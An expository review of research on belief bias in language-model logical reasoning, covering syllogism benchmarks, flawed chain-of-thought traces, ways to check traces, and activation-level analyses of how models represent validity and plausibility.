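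| Problems | Nine other models, average gap | R1-trained Llama | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 33.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| CounterLogic | 4.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| LogicBench | 19.2 | 8.7 | 15.3 |
| FOLIO | 15.5 | 15.3 | 14.8 |

On syllogisms, the reasoning models had essentially no gap. On FOLIO, their gaps were close to the average for the other nine models, whose gaps ranged from 5 to 27 points. The FOLIO gaps may reflect differences in difficulty, so they can't show that the bias returns as soon as arguments get longer. For syllogisms and CounterLogic, the researchers knew which conclusions were true. For the other sets, including FOLIO, they asked the models whether each conclusion was factually correct and sorted the problems by the answers. The two groups of FOLIO problems therefore contain different stories, and those in the conflicting group may be harder, which would produce a gap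 even in a model unaffected by plausibility.

The CounterLogic results are also evidence against length as the explanation. The gap did not grow when the researchers lengthened some arguments by inserting true statements between the premises and the conclusion. It depended much more on the logical rule, and was small for "if p then q; p; therefore q" but about 32 points for "p or q; not p; therefore q". These are averages over all 11 models, so they don't show whether the reasoning models had the same weakness.

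Joishy and colleagues also directly varied how true a conclusion seemed. They had models write evidence for or against it, added this evidence to the problem, and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises alone. Supporting evidence raised accuracy on valid arguments and contrary evidence lowered it, even though the prompt included a warning that the evidence might be fabricated. Because the logical problem stays the same, this result is better evidence than the FOLIO gap that believability itself affects accuracy.

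CoT did not remove the pattern in a smaller comparison on syllogisms. Every model was more accurate with CoT than when it answered immediately, but arguments with believable conclusions were still the easiest, followed by those made of random strings and then those with unbelievable conclusions. A method the researchers call Flag & Reason helped more. They first asked whether the conclusion was factually correct, waited for a yes or no, and then asked in the same conversation whether it followed from the premises. Across all six sets, this cut the average gap from 14 points to 7 and raised accuracy by 4 points. The benefit disappeared when they put both questions in a single prompt.

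The improvement was very uneven. On syllogisms, the average gap fell from 27 points to 11, and GPT-4o's fell from 21 to zero. On FOLIO, the average gap was 15.4 points before and 15.5 after. Either plausibility affects performance on those stories in a way that flagging it can't correct, or the FOLIO gap was never mainly due to plausibility. The reasoning models had no room to improve on syllogisms, and their gaps on FOLIO moved by less than two points, in opposite directions.

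### Obligations and everyday inferences

Written steps help less when the difficulty lies in the meaning of the words. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, who had earlier built the NeuBAROCO syllogisms, studied reasoning about what people must or may do. In a typical problem, the model has to decide whether "it is permitted to answer your question" follows from "it is obligatory to answer your question". They tested five models with immediate answers, with solved examples and with CoT. None of the models had been trained to write long reasoning.

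On problems with a single premise about an obligation or permission, CoT changed accuracy by between −4 and +3 points. Solved examples did much more for some models, raising GPT-4o from 84% to 97%. CoT was more useful on syllogisms about obligations, where it added 5 to 8 points for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. On matching syllogisms about what is certain, it added 14 points for GPT-4o and cost Phi-4 9 points. (The results for Llama 3.3 70B on syllogisms are unusable, because the published table repeats the figures for the smaller Llama model.)

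Ozeki and colleagues also found a content effect with immediate answers. GPT-4o correctly answered 94% of the single-premise problems that fitted common sense and 72% of those that contradicted it. They report that only Phi-4 did better on problems that contradicted common sense, but its two figures seem to be swapped in the table, since only the reverse order fits its overall score and the number of problems of each type. With that correction, all five models showed the effect. They don't break down the CoT results this way, so we can't tell whether CoT reduced the effect.

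The researchers attribute many of the CoT failures to errors in the intermediate steps. In one example, GPT-4o had to decide whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". The expected answer was yes, because whatever is obligatory is permitted. GPT-4o answered no, reasoning that "can choose to" makes taking care of your health optional. That is arguably the better reading of the English sentence, so this may not have been a reasoning error.

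*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, tests this kind of conflict with 20 problems for each of ten patterns of inference. Six of the patterns are either valid in standard logic but sound wrong, or invalid but sound right. For example, standard logic allows the step from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" to "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", because a conditional with a false first part counts as true. The four reasoning models accepted nearly all inferences of this sort. Non-reasoning models with CoT were often closer to everyday judgement, even when they shared a base model with a reasoning model.

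The models' steps sometimes brought in facts irrelevant to the logical form. One problem asked whether a duty to recycle plastic implies a duty to recycle it or incinerate it at home. Under standard logic, it does. A non-reasoning Qwen3 model answered no, giving as one reason that home incineration is bad for health and the environment. A model that used such facts in a syllogism would show a content effect.

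But when Ozeki and colleagues told the models to judge strictly by formal logic, all the non-reasoning models except Llama 3.3 70B did so almost as consistently as the reasoning models. Training to reason may therefore change how a model interprets "does this follow?" as much as how well it reasons. The researchers distinguish their work from studies of content effects, because the argument patterns they chose sound right or wrong whatever the subject. Still, a model that treats every such question as one about formal logic would have an advantage on a standard syllogism test, and an explicit instruction could give other models some of that advantage.

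### Rules with exceptions

Most rules that people reason with have exceptions, so a good reasoner must sometimes withdraw a conclusion. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested whether models do this. In a conversation, a model might be told that tools are generally made of titanium and that a "zibber" is a tool, then asked whether the zibber is made of titanium. It is then given new facts one at a time, such as that the zibber is an exception to the rule, and must answer again after each. The test set has 900 conversations and more than 18,000 questions.

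The researchers measured confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports an existing belief and resist evidence against it. In cases where a model had just answered "yes", they measured how much more accurate it was after a fact that supported that answer than after a fact that defeated it. They tested nine models, one of them both with and without its thinking mode, on two types of problem: chains of general rules, and categories that pass their properties down to subcategories. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and problem type for which they report a test.

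| Model | Gap on chains of rules | Gap on categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (standard mode) | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5-mini (reasoning model) | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Thinking almost eliminated the bias in Qwen3-32B when the same model was tested on the same problems with and without it. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, and on chains of rules it was as biased as Qwen3-32B without thinking. When asked separately, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 95% of the time that a defeating fact weakened the conclusion, but it gave the correct revised answer only 20% of the time.

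Most of the models that Sadhu and colleagues tested this way did worse when they had to state the effect of the new fact before answering the main question, even though the first statement could serve as a written step. For Qwen3-32B without thinking, the gap rose from 0.67 to 0.82. By contrast, an extra question beforehand usually helped in Flag & Reason, which suggests that the content of a preliminary step matters more than having one.

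These results aren't evidence of a content effect, because all the objects have invented names and the models had no real-world beliefs about them. Any bias came from the conversation itself. The measure also has a flaw similar to those of the simpler scores for belief bias. Repeating "yes" is right after supporting evidence and wrong after defeating evidence, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have the maximum gap of 1 without favouring its earlier answers. The study does show that models with a reasoning mode can fail to withdraw a conclusion when the text they are given defeats it. A model that wrote down a plausible but wrong conclusion early in its own steps might also fail to withdraw it.

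Reasoning models also differ widely when they have to look for evidence themselves. In the rule-discovery games of *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a model proposes examples to find out a hidden rule. Models that mostly proposed examples fitting their current guess did worse than those that looked for counterexamples. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed fitting examples less often than GPT-5-mini, with confirmation-bias ratios of 27% and 39%. It solved 75% of the games, against 41% for the best model without reasoning training. Yet two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, did worse than every model without such training. Again, the "bias" is towards the model's own guess, which need not be plausible in the ordinary sense.

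### The leading models of 2026

Nobody seems to have published a test of the leading models of 2026 on matched syllogisms of all four kinds. Based on older results, these models would likely score close to 100%. Such a score would not show a belief bias, but the models could still have one on longer arguments, where they have more opportunities to use a believable statement that the premises don't support.

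The closest test of more recent models uses questions with no single right answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked six models 220 questions about how the world would differ if, for example, smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3. GPT-5.4, also from OpenAI, graded the answers, but its scores agreed fairly well with human judges' scores.

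One of the faults Wang and colleagues looked for was "premise drift", in which an answer departs from the imagined situation. Real-world knowledge could plausibly interfere with long reasoning in this way. Among answers that scored below 60, they found it in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's, 30.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 38.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The rates across all answers would be lower if better answers drifted less. Unsupported causal links were a more common fault in every model. The study also had no matching questions with realistic premises, so we cannot tell how much of the difficulty came from having to set aside what is true.

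## How written steps can look valid and still not support the conclusion

Scores like CE and BPA use only a model's verdicts, so checking whether the steps support a verdict requires reading the trace. Maraia and colleagues print a trace in which an unnamed model judges this argument: all cows are mammals; some mammals are not birds; therefore no birds are cows.

The conclusion is true, but the premises do not establish it. Imagine a world that contains just two individuals, 1 and 2. Both are mammals, and 1 is also a cow and a bird:

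cows = {1}, birds = {1}, mammals = {1, 2}

Every cow is a mammal, and one mammal, 2, is not a bird, so both premises are true. The conclusion is false, because 1 is both a bird and a cow. A world like this, with true premises and a false conclusion, is a counter-model, and one is enough to show that an argument is invalid. The argument is invalid even though real birds can't be cows, because the premises don't rule out a cow that is a bird. They establish that some mammals are not birds, but leave open whether the cows are among them.

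The model's answer begins with the verdict that the argument is valid, "a classic example" of valid deduction. It then states that cows are mammals, that some mammals are not birds, and that a bird cannot be a cow "because a bird is not a mammal". The final sentence repeats the verdict.

The whole argument depends on the statement that a bird is not a mammal, which is true but is not one of the premises. "No birds are cows" does follow from "all cows are mammals" and "no birds are mammals", since an animal that was both a bird and a cow would have to be a mammal and not a mammal. But this argument no longer needs the original second premise. The trace is a good argument for a different problem, and a quick reader would find nothing false in it except the verdict.

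Maraia and colleagues conclude that the model confused plausibility with validity. This is probably right, but the trace is also consistent with the model having misread "some mammals are not birds" as "no mammals are birds", which is equivalent to the premise it added. Ozeki and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 made this mistake when it translated "a certain police officer is not a public servant" into a logical formula meaning that no police officer is a public servant.

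An argument with the same form but different content could help decide between the explanations, such as "All cows are mammals; some mammals are not farm animals; therefore no farm animals are cows." Because the conclusion is false, a model that relies on plausibility should reject this argument, while a model that misreads "some are not" as "none are" should also accept this one.

The model also announced its verdict at the start of the trace, although the prompt told it to analyse each premise, then decide whether the conclusion followed, and state its answer last. Since a language model writes its text in order, reasons that come after a verdict can't have produced it, though they could have led to a different verdict at the end. The order doesn't show what did produce the verdict. It could have been, for example, the conclusion's plausibility or the argument's resemblance to textbook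 syllogisms, most of which are valid.

### Other ways for steps to go wrong

In the cows trace the added premise was true, but models also add false ones. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, collected many such traces by altering models' activations (the numbers that represent the text inside a model) to push the models towards wrong answers. In one trace, a model was asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. It wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered yes. That answer would be reasonable if the premise were true.

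Models can invent premises without any such interference. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which models were given a list of known facts and had to select the premises needed to prove a conclusion. The models returned some premises that were not on the list, apparently to force a valid inference.

A model can also reverse a premise, reading "all A are B" as "all B are A", as people often do. This mistake is called illicit conversion, and it includes reading "some A are not B" as "some B are not A".

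In a constructed example, all birds have feathers and penguins have feathers, therefore penguins are birds. This argument has the same invalid form as the roses argument. A trace might defend it by writing, "Animals with feathers are birds. Penguins have feathers, so they are birds." The trace has reversed the first premise, which is easy to miss because the reversed version is also true. A reader can't tell whether the model misread the premise or recalled a fact about animals.

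Ozeki and colleagues report that, in one case, GPT-4 took "all animals are tomatoes" to mean that the set of animals is identical to the set of tomatoes. They also labelled 66 problems in which reversing a premise makes an unsupported conclusion seem to follow. Answering immediately in English, GPT-4 got 41% of these right, compared with 50% of all problems whose premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion. With so few problems, the difference is only suggestive.

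The same slip can happen with words like "above". In another trace from Cox and colleagues, one premise was that the golfer Mel had finished above Ada. The model wrote that this "means Ada finished above Mel" and concluded that Ada had come first.

Sometimes the steps are correct but the final answer contradicts them. One of Cox and colleagues' models had to judge the claim that a sports car was the newest of three vehicles. It wrote that the sports car was older than the jeep and the jeep older than the wagon, and correctly inferred that the sports car was older than the wagon. It then accepted the claim, although its steps implied that the sports car was the oldest.

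A model can also confuse soundness with validity and reject a valid argument because a premise is false. For the whales argument, a constructed trace might read, "Whales are mammals, but they swim and do not walk. The first premise is false, so the argument is invalid." The statements before the verdict are true but irrelevant to whether the conclusion follows. This fault may matter in practice, because most of the bias that remained when Qwen2.5-7B wrote steps was a tendency to reject valid arguments with implausible conclusions.

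Ozeki and colleagues' 2026 study reports a similar case, in which the Qwen3 model rejected the recycling inference. Its written steps correctly stated the rule that "P" implies "P or Q", but then set the rule aside because of "normative implications". This is less clearly an error than the whales case, since most people would also reject the inference.

### Why true premises are not enough

Cox and colleagues classify traces by two questions: whether all the premises in the trace are true, and whether the conclusion follows from them.

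| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

The Messi and golf traces are confabulations, and the sports car trace is a case of non-entailment. Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify only traces that ended in a wrong answer. None of these should count as sound reasoning, because a conclusion that follows from true premises must be true, but GPT-5-mini labelled 5 of a sample of 200 as sound reasoning. When it classified the same 200 again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label as before.

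The cows trace is hard to place in this table because its classification depends on what counts as its conclusion. If the conclusion is "no birds are cows", the reasoning is sound, even though the verdict was wrong, because all the premises are true, including the one the trace added, and the conclusion follows from them. If the conclusion is "the argument is valid", the trace is a case of non-entailment, because facts about real birds don't show that the original premises were sufficient.

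Conversely, a correct answer to the whales problem would count as a confabulation in the table. The answer would derive "whales walk" from the premises that all mammals walk and that whales are mammals. It would get that label because the first premise is false and the conclusion follows.

The table suits most of Cox and colleagues' questions, which were about what is true or acceptable in the real world. In a test of validity, a premise counts if the problem supplied it, whether or not it is true. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) defines deduction this way, as reasoning strictly from the given premises without outside knowledge. Replacing "true" in the table with "given, or derived from what was given" solves both problems. The whales answer then counts as correct, and the cows trace belongs with the other traces whose conclusions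 follow only with an added premise.

### How to check a trace

A reader can find most of these faults in four steps:

1. List every premise the trace relies on, including those that appear only after a word like "because".
2. Compare the list with the premises in the problem, and mark any that the trace added, reversed or strengthened.
3. Replace the nouns in the original argument with letters, so that real-world knowledge can't fill gaps.
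4. Look for a counter-model to the original argument.

For the cows argument, the comparison shows one addition, "no birds are mammals". In letters, the original argument is that all C are M and some M are not B, therefore no B are C. The easiest way to find a counter-model is to make the conclusion false and then add only what the premises require. An individual that is both B and C makes the conclusion false. It must also be M, because all C are M. The second premise requires another individual that is M but not B. Both premises are true in this world and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

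When an argument is valid, the same search for a counter-model fails because it leads to a contradiction. "Whales walk" is false only if some whale doesn't walk. But that whale is a mammal by the second premise, so it must walk by the first.

The search for a counter-model is always short. If classes may be empty, three individuals are enough, because the two premises and the denial of the conclusion each require at most one. Whether classes may be empty sometimes affects whether an argument is valid. For example, "all unicorns are animals, all unicorns have horns, therefore some animals have horns" is valid if there must be at least one unicorn. If there need not be, a world without unicorns or horned animals is a counter-model. Bertolazzi and colleagues assumed in their 2024 study that no class was empty, which is partly why they counted 27 of the 64 possible pairs of premises as having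 a valid conclusion. A language model that allows empty classes could be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

A correct verdict does not guarantee good steps. If a model accepted the robins argument because "robins obviously have feathers", its verdict would be right but the reason would not support it. To support a verdict of "invalid", a trace has to describe a possibility that the premises leave open. GPT-4 did this in an example from Ozeki and colleagues. The premises were that one of Taro's friends was also Paul's friend, and that none of Paul's friends were German. The question was whether any of Taro's friends were German. GPT-4 wrote that the shared friend could not be German but that Taro might have other friends who were, so the premises did not settle the question.

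People don't naturally check traces in this way. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that participants looking for errors in long traces searched the web or compared statements with what they already knew. Either method would confirm that a bird is not a mammal, so the cows trace would pass. Participants also found long traces repetitive and hard to follow, especially when the model corrected itself or jumped between ideas.

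Automatic checkers can make a similar mistake. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a system that translates each step into logic. If a step doesn't follow from earlier statements, the system prompts a language model for a supporting premise, taken either from the problem or from common sense. This is sensible for everyday reasoning, which often relies on unstated facts, such as the fact that a father is a parent. But for the cows trace, common sense would supply the premise that the model should not have used. A checker for syllogisms would have to count such premises as faults.

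Language models can also check steps directly, but they miss some errors. In one case from *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), ChatGPT failed to flag a step that used numbers with no basis in the problem, because it wrongly treated them as derivable from the numbers given. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, on 200 items in a benchmark category for logically invalid steps. The models identified the first faulty step 71% to 77% of the time. Giving them the correct answer to the problem made no consistent difference.

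### How common faulty traces are

Maraia and colleagues say the pattern in the cows trace is consistent, but they give only this one example and no count. Their scores do limit how often it can occur, because the pattern ends in a wrong verdict and so can't be more common than wrong verdicts.

The test had equal numbers of each kind of item, so Qwen-2.5-7B's English BPA of 81.7 with written steps implies that it got at least 82% of belief-conflict items right. The pattern can therefore affect at most 18% of them. Mistral-7B's BPA of 34.3 implies that it got no more than 47% of belief-conflict items right, assuming that it did better on belief-consistent ones. "Consistently" could therefore fairly describe Mistral-7B, but not Qwen-2.5-7B.

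The number of wrong verdicts also sets a minimum for the number of faulty traces in general, because a trace that uses only the given premises and makes no mistakes can't reach the wrong verdict. The true number is probably higher, since some correct verdicts also rest on bad steps. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) reports a manual reading of 55 ChatGPT traces on simple inference problems. About 24% reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and only about 15% were clear and correct throughout. These problems were not designed to set logic against belief, and the model is now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about how current models handle syllogisms.

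Saparov and He (2022) came closer to what is needed in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* by grading individual steps while varying how true the premises were. In a typical problem, the premises were that each cat is a carnivore, that no carnivore is herbivorous and that Fae is a cat, along with other facts. The model had to decide whether it was true that Fae is not herbivorous. Some versions used true categories, some shuffled real words to produce mostly false statements such as "all mammals are cats", and some used invented words such as "wumpus". A program translated every sentence of the model's reasoning into logic and checked whether it followed from what came before.

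The strongest model tested, a version of InstructGPT from OpenAI, did much better when the premises were true. With true premises, it could use what it already knew to skip steps. It did slightly worse with false premises than with invented words. On the longest problems with invented words, about 93% of its steps were valid and about 6% invalid. When a proof failed, the first step off the correct path was usually valid but unhelpful, such as deducing that Fae is a mammal when the question was about what Fae eats.

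These results suggest that plausible content can help a model find the steps of a proof, as well as make bad steps look acceptable. But every statement in the test could be proved or disproved from the premises. The test had no equivalent of the cows argument, where the conclusion is true but the premises neither prove nor disprove it, so it could not show how often a model adds a fact to fill such a gap. When all the premises were true, the program also could not distinguish statements the model had derived from those it had remembered.

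Older results from base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, need further caution. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, point out that good textbooks contain deliberate examples of wrong answers. A base model that writes an invalid step may be imitating such an example rather than trying and failing to reason correctly. This doesn't apply to InstructGPT or the model that produced the cows trace, since both were trained to follow instructions.

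Counting faults by hand would also require readers to agree on how to interpret the traces, which is difficult. Ozeki and colleagues (2026) had two people label the style of 34 traces from each of two related Qwen3 models as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Their agreement was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers derived the labels from explicit cues the readers had marked, such as "in logic" or "normally", agreement rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the other. The readers judged only style, but whether a model added or misread a premise can be just as ambiguous.

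## How plausibility and validity are represented inside the model

The cows trace ends in a wrong verdict, but we can't tell from its text whether plausibility was the cause. Researchers can look for the cause in the model's activations, which it computes for each token at each layer. If a model represents "this conclusion is true" and "this argument is valid" in much the same way, a believable conclusion could push it towards "valid" whatever the premises are. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for this overlap in the ten models whose content effects they had measured.

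### Building and testing the vectors

They gave each model two tasks. In one, it judged whether syllogisms were valid or invalid. In the other, it judged whether single statements, taken from the possible conclusions of those syllogisms, were true or false in the real world. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the model wrote its label. At each layer, they averaged the activations for all the arguments the model had labelled valid and subtracted the average for those it had labelled invalid. They did the same with the statements:

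validity vector = average("valid") − average("invalid")

plausibility vector = average("true") − average("false")

The labels are the model's own answers, right or wrong, because the researchers wanted to capture what the model treats as valid or true.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for "valid", (1, 1) for "invalid", (5, 6) for "true" and (2, 2) for "false". Subtracting "invalid" from "valid" gives a validity vector of (3, 0), and subtracting "false" from "true" gives a plausibility vector of (3, 4). Their dot product is 9 and their lengths are 3 and 5, so the cosine similarity is 9/15, or 0.6.

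To test whether the vectors affect answers, the researchers steered the models by changing their activations as they ran. They added the validity vector if a model had answered "invalid" and subtracted it if the model had answered "valid". The share of answers that flipped, called steering power, was close to zero in the early layers and close to 1 in some of the late ones, for both vectors, with and without written steps.

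There is more evidence that both kinds of information appear fairly late in the model. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read validity and plausibility from the activations of eight smaller models (*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*). For both properties, the probes did best in the third quarter of the layers.

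Bertolazzi and colleagues compared their vectors only in layers where steering power exceeded 0.75. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average cosine between the validity and plausibility vectors was about 0.5 to 0.64. They also built vectors for two control tasks, judging whether a request was harmful or harmless and whether one term was broader or narrower than another (such as "trees" and "pines"). The cosine with the validity vector was between 0.10 and 0.13 for one control and between −0.12 and −0.17 for the other.

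A cosine of 0.64 is high by comparison, but at most 41% (0.64 squared) of each vector's squared length lies along the other. The models therefore don't represent validity and plausibility as a single property.

The overlap was still large enough that adding or subtracting the plausibility vector flipped judgements of validity, and doing the same with the validity vector flipped judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, steering power across tasks exceeded 0.75 in at least one layer. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it reached about 0.5.

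These flips show that the overlap can affect answers, but not how much it does in normal use. Steering adds the whole average difference between "true" and "false" answers, and a believable conclusion in an ordinary syllogism may shift the activations much less. The researchers also report cross-task steering only between validity and plausibility. Steering validity judgements with the two control vectors would have shown how many answers flip when any vector of a similar size is added.

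### Does closer alignment go with a larger content effect?

In their regression of CE on the type of prompt, Bertolazzi and colleagues adjusted for the average cosine between the two vectors. The fitted equation, leaving out a small adjustment for each model, was

CE = −0.260 + 0.557 × cosine + 0.188 (for direct answers only)

The coefficient for the cosine was statistically significant (p = 0.017) but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 1.01. At a cosine of 0.55, the equation predicts a CE of 0.23 for direct answers and 0.05 with written steps. A change in alignment alone would produce the same drop only if the cosine fell by about 0.34, to 0.21. Alignment may help explain why some models are more biased than others, but it explains little of CoT's effect on CE.

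Causation could also run partly the other way, because the researchers built the validity vector from the models' own answers. A biased model labels more arguments valid when their conclusions are plausible, so its "valid" and "invalid" groups differ in plausibility too. The published accuracies for Qwen2.5-32B show that, with direct answers, 67% of the test arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, against 38% of those it called invalid. Subtracting one group's average from the other's would leave some plausibility in the validity vector, and more of it in more biased models. Bias would then raise the cosine, even if the cosine had no effect on bias.

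When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its steps, the two figures were 53% and 49%, so this source of overlap almost disappeared. If it had been the main cause of the alignment, the cosine should have fallen sharply when the models wrote steps.

### Why the alignment survives written steps

Across the ten models, cosine alignment did not differ significantly between direct answers and CoT (p = 0.625), although CE did. Cross-task steering still worked after the model had written its steps. Taken at face value, these results mean that CoT makes models much less biased without making them represent validity and plausibility more separately.

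A p-value of 0.625 doesn't show that the alignment was the same in both conditions. It comes from a Mann-Whitney test, which treats the two sets of results as independent even though they came from the same models. Comparing each model with itself would have been more sensitive. But the cosines for the two main models stayed well above those for the controls in both conditions, so CoT clearly didn't remove the overlap.

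One possible explanation is that the reasoning steps provide evidence that outweighs plausibility. Both would still shift the answer along the same direction, but a proof or counterexample would shift it further than a believable conclusion. Plots of Qwen2.5-32B's activations are consistent with this. With direct answers, many items lay near the boundary between "valid" and "invalid". With CoT, the items formed tighter groups that were further apart, so the same shift from plausibility would change fewer verdicts.

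There is some evidence that written statements can influence a model through a direction of this kind. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of sentences such as "four children are playing in some water" and "the children are wet". They found directions in the activations that tracked whether a sentence was true. When they shifted the first sentence along such a direction, the truth reading of the second tended to shift too, which suggests that the models partly used this direction to draw the inference. A correct step in a reasoning trace could affect the verdict in the same way, but so could a true but irrelevant step, since unrelated sentences also changed the truth readings.

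The activations may even contain the correct answer before the model can express it. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave eight models 80 questions whose evidence contradicted common sense, such as by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the evidence-supported answer at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Writing out steps might help a model use this information. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and pushing the activations along a single direction did not reliably change the answers in this study.

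According to the signal detection estimates, plausibility had less influence on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-8B when they wrote steps. If the steps had only added stronger evidence that outweighed plausibility, that influence would have stayed the same, so outweighing can't be the whole explanation for every model.

A simpler explanation is that the researchers measured activations at the last token before the label, which with CoT comes after all the steps. If the trace has just stated that the conclusion follows, the model only has to turn that statement into the word "valid". Because the researchers sorted activations by the label that followed, their vector captures the difference between being about to write "valid" and being about to write "invalid". That difference could look the same whether the verdict came from plausibility, a proof or a mistake. Steering at this point could flip the final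 word without affecting the reasoning before it.

The finding is therefore compatible with plausibility having influenced the steps only a little or a great deal. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at the last token, and suggest tracking plausibility and validity through the whole generated text. Steering plausibility at the end of each written sentence would be a more direct test, because it would show whether plausibility changes the next step. Probes applied before the first step instead test whether the answer is already settled.

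### A shared signal for "correct"

The overlap may also arise partly because "true" and "valid" are both positive answers. The shared direction could represent a general "yes" rather than a confusion between truth and validity.

The controls rule out the simplest version of this idea, that any choice between two labels produces the overlap. All four tasks asked for one of two labels in similar prompts, and the task about broader and narrower terms used the same nouns as the syllogisms, so the control vectors should have shared the overlap too. The overlap could still come from a general signal for "that is correct", because calling a statement true or an argument valid endorses a claim as correct, while calling a request harmless or a term broader does not. A better control would be a judgement of correctness unrelated to facts or logic, such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

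Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, show that the way a model has to express a judgement can matter a great deal in late layers. They computed a direction by subtracting one average activation from another, grouping items by their correct labels instead of the model's answers. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, this direction separated the "yes" items from the "no" items with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.50 when they negated the questions, so that "no" meant what "yes" had meant before. Removing the part of the direction associated with expressing the answer raised it to 0.83.

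On questions about whether an answer was correct, the part that Jang and colleagues removed made up about half of the direction's squared length. If half the squared length of both the validity and plausibility vectors came from the same approval signal, and the other halves were unrelated, their cosine would be exactly 0.5. This is only an illustration, because Jang and colleagues studied different tasks, and the part they removed usually had about eight dimensions, so two vectors could point in different directions within it. But it shows that a cosine of 0.5 or 0.6 need not mean that a model confuses logical validity with factual truth. Negating the question made almost no difference halfway through the layers, so comparing the vectors there might reduce the problem, provided that steering still worked.

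Asking a model for a verdict can make its representations of different kinds of correctness look more similar. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sums and tested them on facts about cities. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly when the model only read the statements. When the prompt asked the model to evaluate them, the average transfer score was 0.96. Bertolazzi and colleagues always asked for a verdict, so their prompts may have increased the overlap they measured.

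However, a shared signal for correctness does not always produce a cosine as high as the one between validity and plausibility. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) built probes to predict whether a model's answers were right on seven sets of questions. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, and only pairs from very similar sets of questions exceeded 0.7. By that standard, validity and plausibility are unusually close. The comparison is rough because these probes were built differently and predicted whether an answer was right, not which answer the model would give.

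Cosine is also an imperfect measure of whether two directions work alike, because it gives dimensions in which the activations barely vary as much weight as the others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tried to predict how well a probe for one kind of truth would work on another. Ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation, and a version that gave more weight to dimensions with more variation explained 98%. Probes for logical truths, such as "if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C", worked well on empirical facts, and vice versa. But the researchers found other directions that worked for only one kind of truth, so a model can have both general and specific representations of truth. Validity and plausibility may likewise have both shared and separate representations.

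### A circuit for syllogisms

Vectors summarise a whole layer and don't show which parts of the model carry out the inference. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for those parts in GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019 with 345 million parameters. They gave it unfinished arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and measured how far it scored C above B as the next word.

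Their main method was activation patching. They ran the model on a normal argument and on a corrupted one, in which they had changed the second B to another letter so that the premises no longer connected. They then copied activations from the normal run into the corrupted run, one part at a time, to see which parts restored the preference for C. This led them to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, which worked in four stages:

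1. Some heads repeat the first premise, which favours the wrong answer, B.
2. Other heads detect that B appears in both premises.
3. One head in particular suppresses B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the sentence, where it becomes the preferred answer.

This is closer to correcting a tendency to repeat than to applying a rule of logic, but it was the mechanism the model relied on. Disabling these heads reduced performance, and keeping them while replacing every other head's output with an average fully restored it.

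Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. The circuit was still necessary, since disabling it made the model worse whether the premises were true or false. The circuit alone recovered much of the original performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are".

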